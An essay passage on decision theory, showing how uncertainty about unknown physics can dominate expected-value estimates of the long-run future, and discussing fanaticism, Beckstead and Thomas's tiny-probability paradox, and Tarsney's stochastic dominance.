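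People often defend appeals to unknown physics by saying that they predict nothing in particular and only make us less certain, so they should widen the range of a forecast without moving its centre. Suppose we forecast how powerful some technology will become, and our uncertainty follows a bell curve measured in orders of magnitude. The table shows what happens when the curve's standard deviation doubles.

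| | Standard deviation of one order of magnitude | Two orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of beating a tenth of the central estimate | 84% | 69% |
| Chance of beating 1,000 times the central estimate | 0.1% | 7% |
| Average outcome, as a multiple of the central estimate | 14 | 40,000 |

The wider range makes spectacular results more likely and modest ones less likely. Ord and colleagues found the same pattern in estimates of risk, where doubts about an argument raise very low probabilities and reduce very high ones. It is therefore a mistake to cite unknown physics as a reason to be more confident that a superintelligence will manage something modest.

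Allowing for unknown physics would widen the forecast mostly at the upper end. An undiscovered law would probably leave most ordinary machines unaffected and add a small chance of results beyond the known-physics limit. The median would hardly move, but the average could rise enormously, which matters to anyone who bases decisions on averages.

### The value of the long-run future

The standard way to make decisions by averages is to maximise *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) quotes a famous example based on Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain the equivalent of 10^52 human lives. Even if that estimate has a 1% chance of being right, reducing the risk of human extinction by one part in 10^20 would be worth 0.01 × 10^52 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives.

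The possibility of new physics can dominate an estimate of the future's value even if it barely changes the forecast of any single capability. If new physics has probability q and would make the future K times as valuable as known physics allows, it contributes qK to the expected value, compared with 1 − q from known physics. With q at 0.006, new physics accounts for more than half the total once K is above 166, and for practically all of it if K is ten billion.

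Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* gives the most extreme case. A donor has $2,000, which could either save one person from malaria for certain or pay for research into computers made of positronium, a pairing of an electron with a positron. If the universe has the right structure, such computers might run for ever and support infinitely many happy lives. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is one in 10^100.

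The universe probably does not allow unlimited computation. If the density of dark energy stays constant, space will never cool below about 2 × 10^-30 kelvin. Under Landauer's limit, the energy in a kilogram of matter could then erase at most about 4 × 10^69 bits. If dark energy instead fades away, that minimum temperature may not apply. The disputed measurements of dark energy make no difference to an engineer, but they could matter more than anything else in physics for how much computation is ultimately possible.

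Philosophers call this kind of reasoning *fanatical*. A fanatic holds that a large enough prize would make a gamble better than a guaranteed benefit, however good the benefit and however small the chance of winning. Most people find that absurd. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as with a rate of one in a million.

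Rejecting fanaticism can also mean refusing trades that seem sensible. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates this with a story. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one with a 99.9% chance of giving her ten years, and she accepts. He then offers a hundred years at a slightly lower probability, and continues making offers of this kind. After 50,000 swaps, each of which seemed sensible, she holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

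She could have avoided this only by refusing at least one swap that offered an enormous gain for a tiny extra risk. Otherwise she has to accept that the last ticket is better than the first, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. The most natural reason to refuse is that value has a ceiling, so beyond some point extra years add almost nothing. But if the total value in the world has a ceiling, what a new life adds depends on how much value there has already been. Whether to fund a hospital today could then depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

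Tarsney suggests replacing expected value with *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. This rule alone settles very few choices. But when both options include people's deep uncertainty about how much value the universe contains apart from anything they do, many ordinary good bets dominate their alternatives, while gambles on minuscule probabilities usually remain optional. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people can set formal decision theory aside when it gives bad results, as they did for most of history.

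Acting on a probability of 10^-20 is much more open to the charge of fanaticism than acting on one of 0.006. Homeowners buy fire insurance even though a house has less than a 0.6% chance of catching fire in a given year. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point about AI disasters, to which researchers assign probabilities that are far from tiny. But 0.006 was an invented figure for the chance that new physics would be useful at all. The charge is fair when applied to the chance that one particular donation or policy would make the difference, which is far smaller.

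Even people who accept fanatical reasoning get little guidance from a law that nobody has discovered. Ord and colleagues faced the objection that dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world. They answered that not dropping it seems just as likely to, so the possibilities cancel out. Similarly, nobody knows which present action would bring an unknown law's benefits closer, or whether the law would bring disasters instead. Preventing human extinction is an exception, because it preserves the chance to use whatever laws there are. But anyone who accepts this reasoning already has reason to prevent extinction, because 10^52 lives are at stake under known physics.
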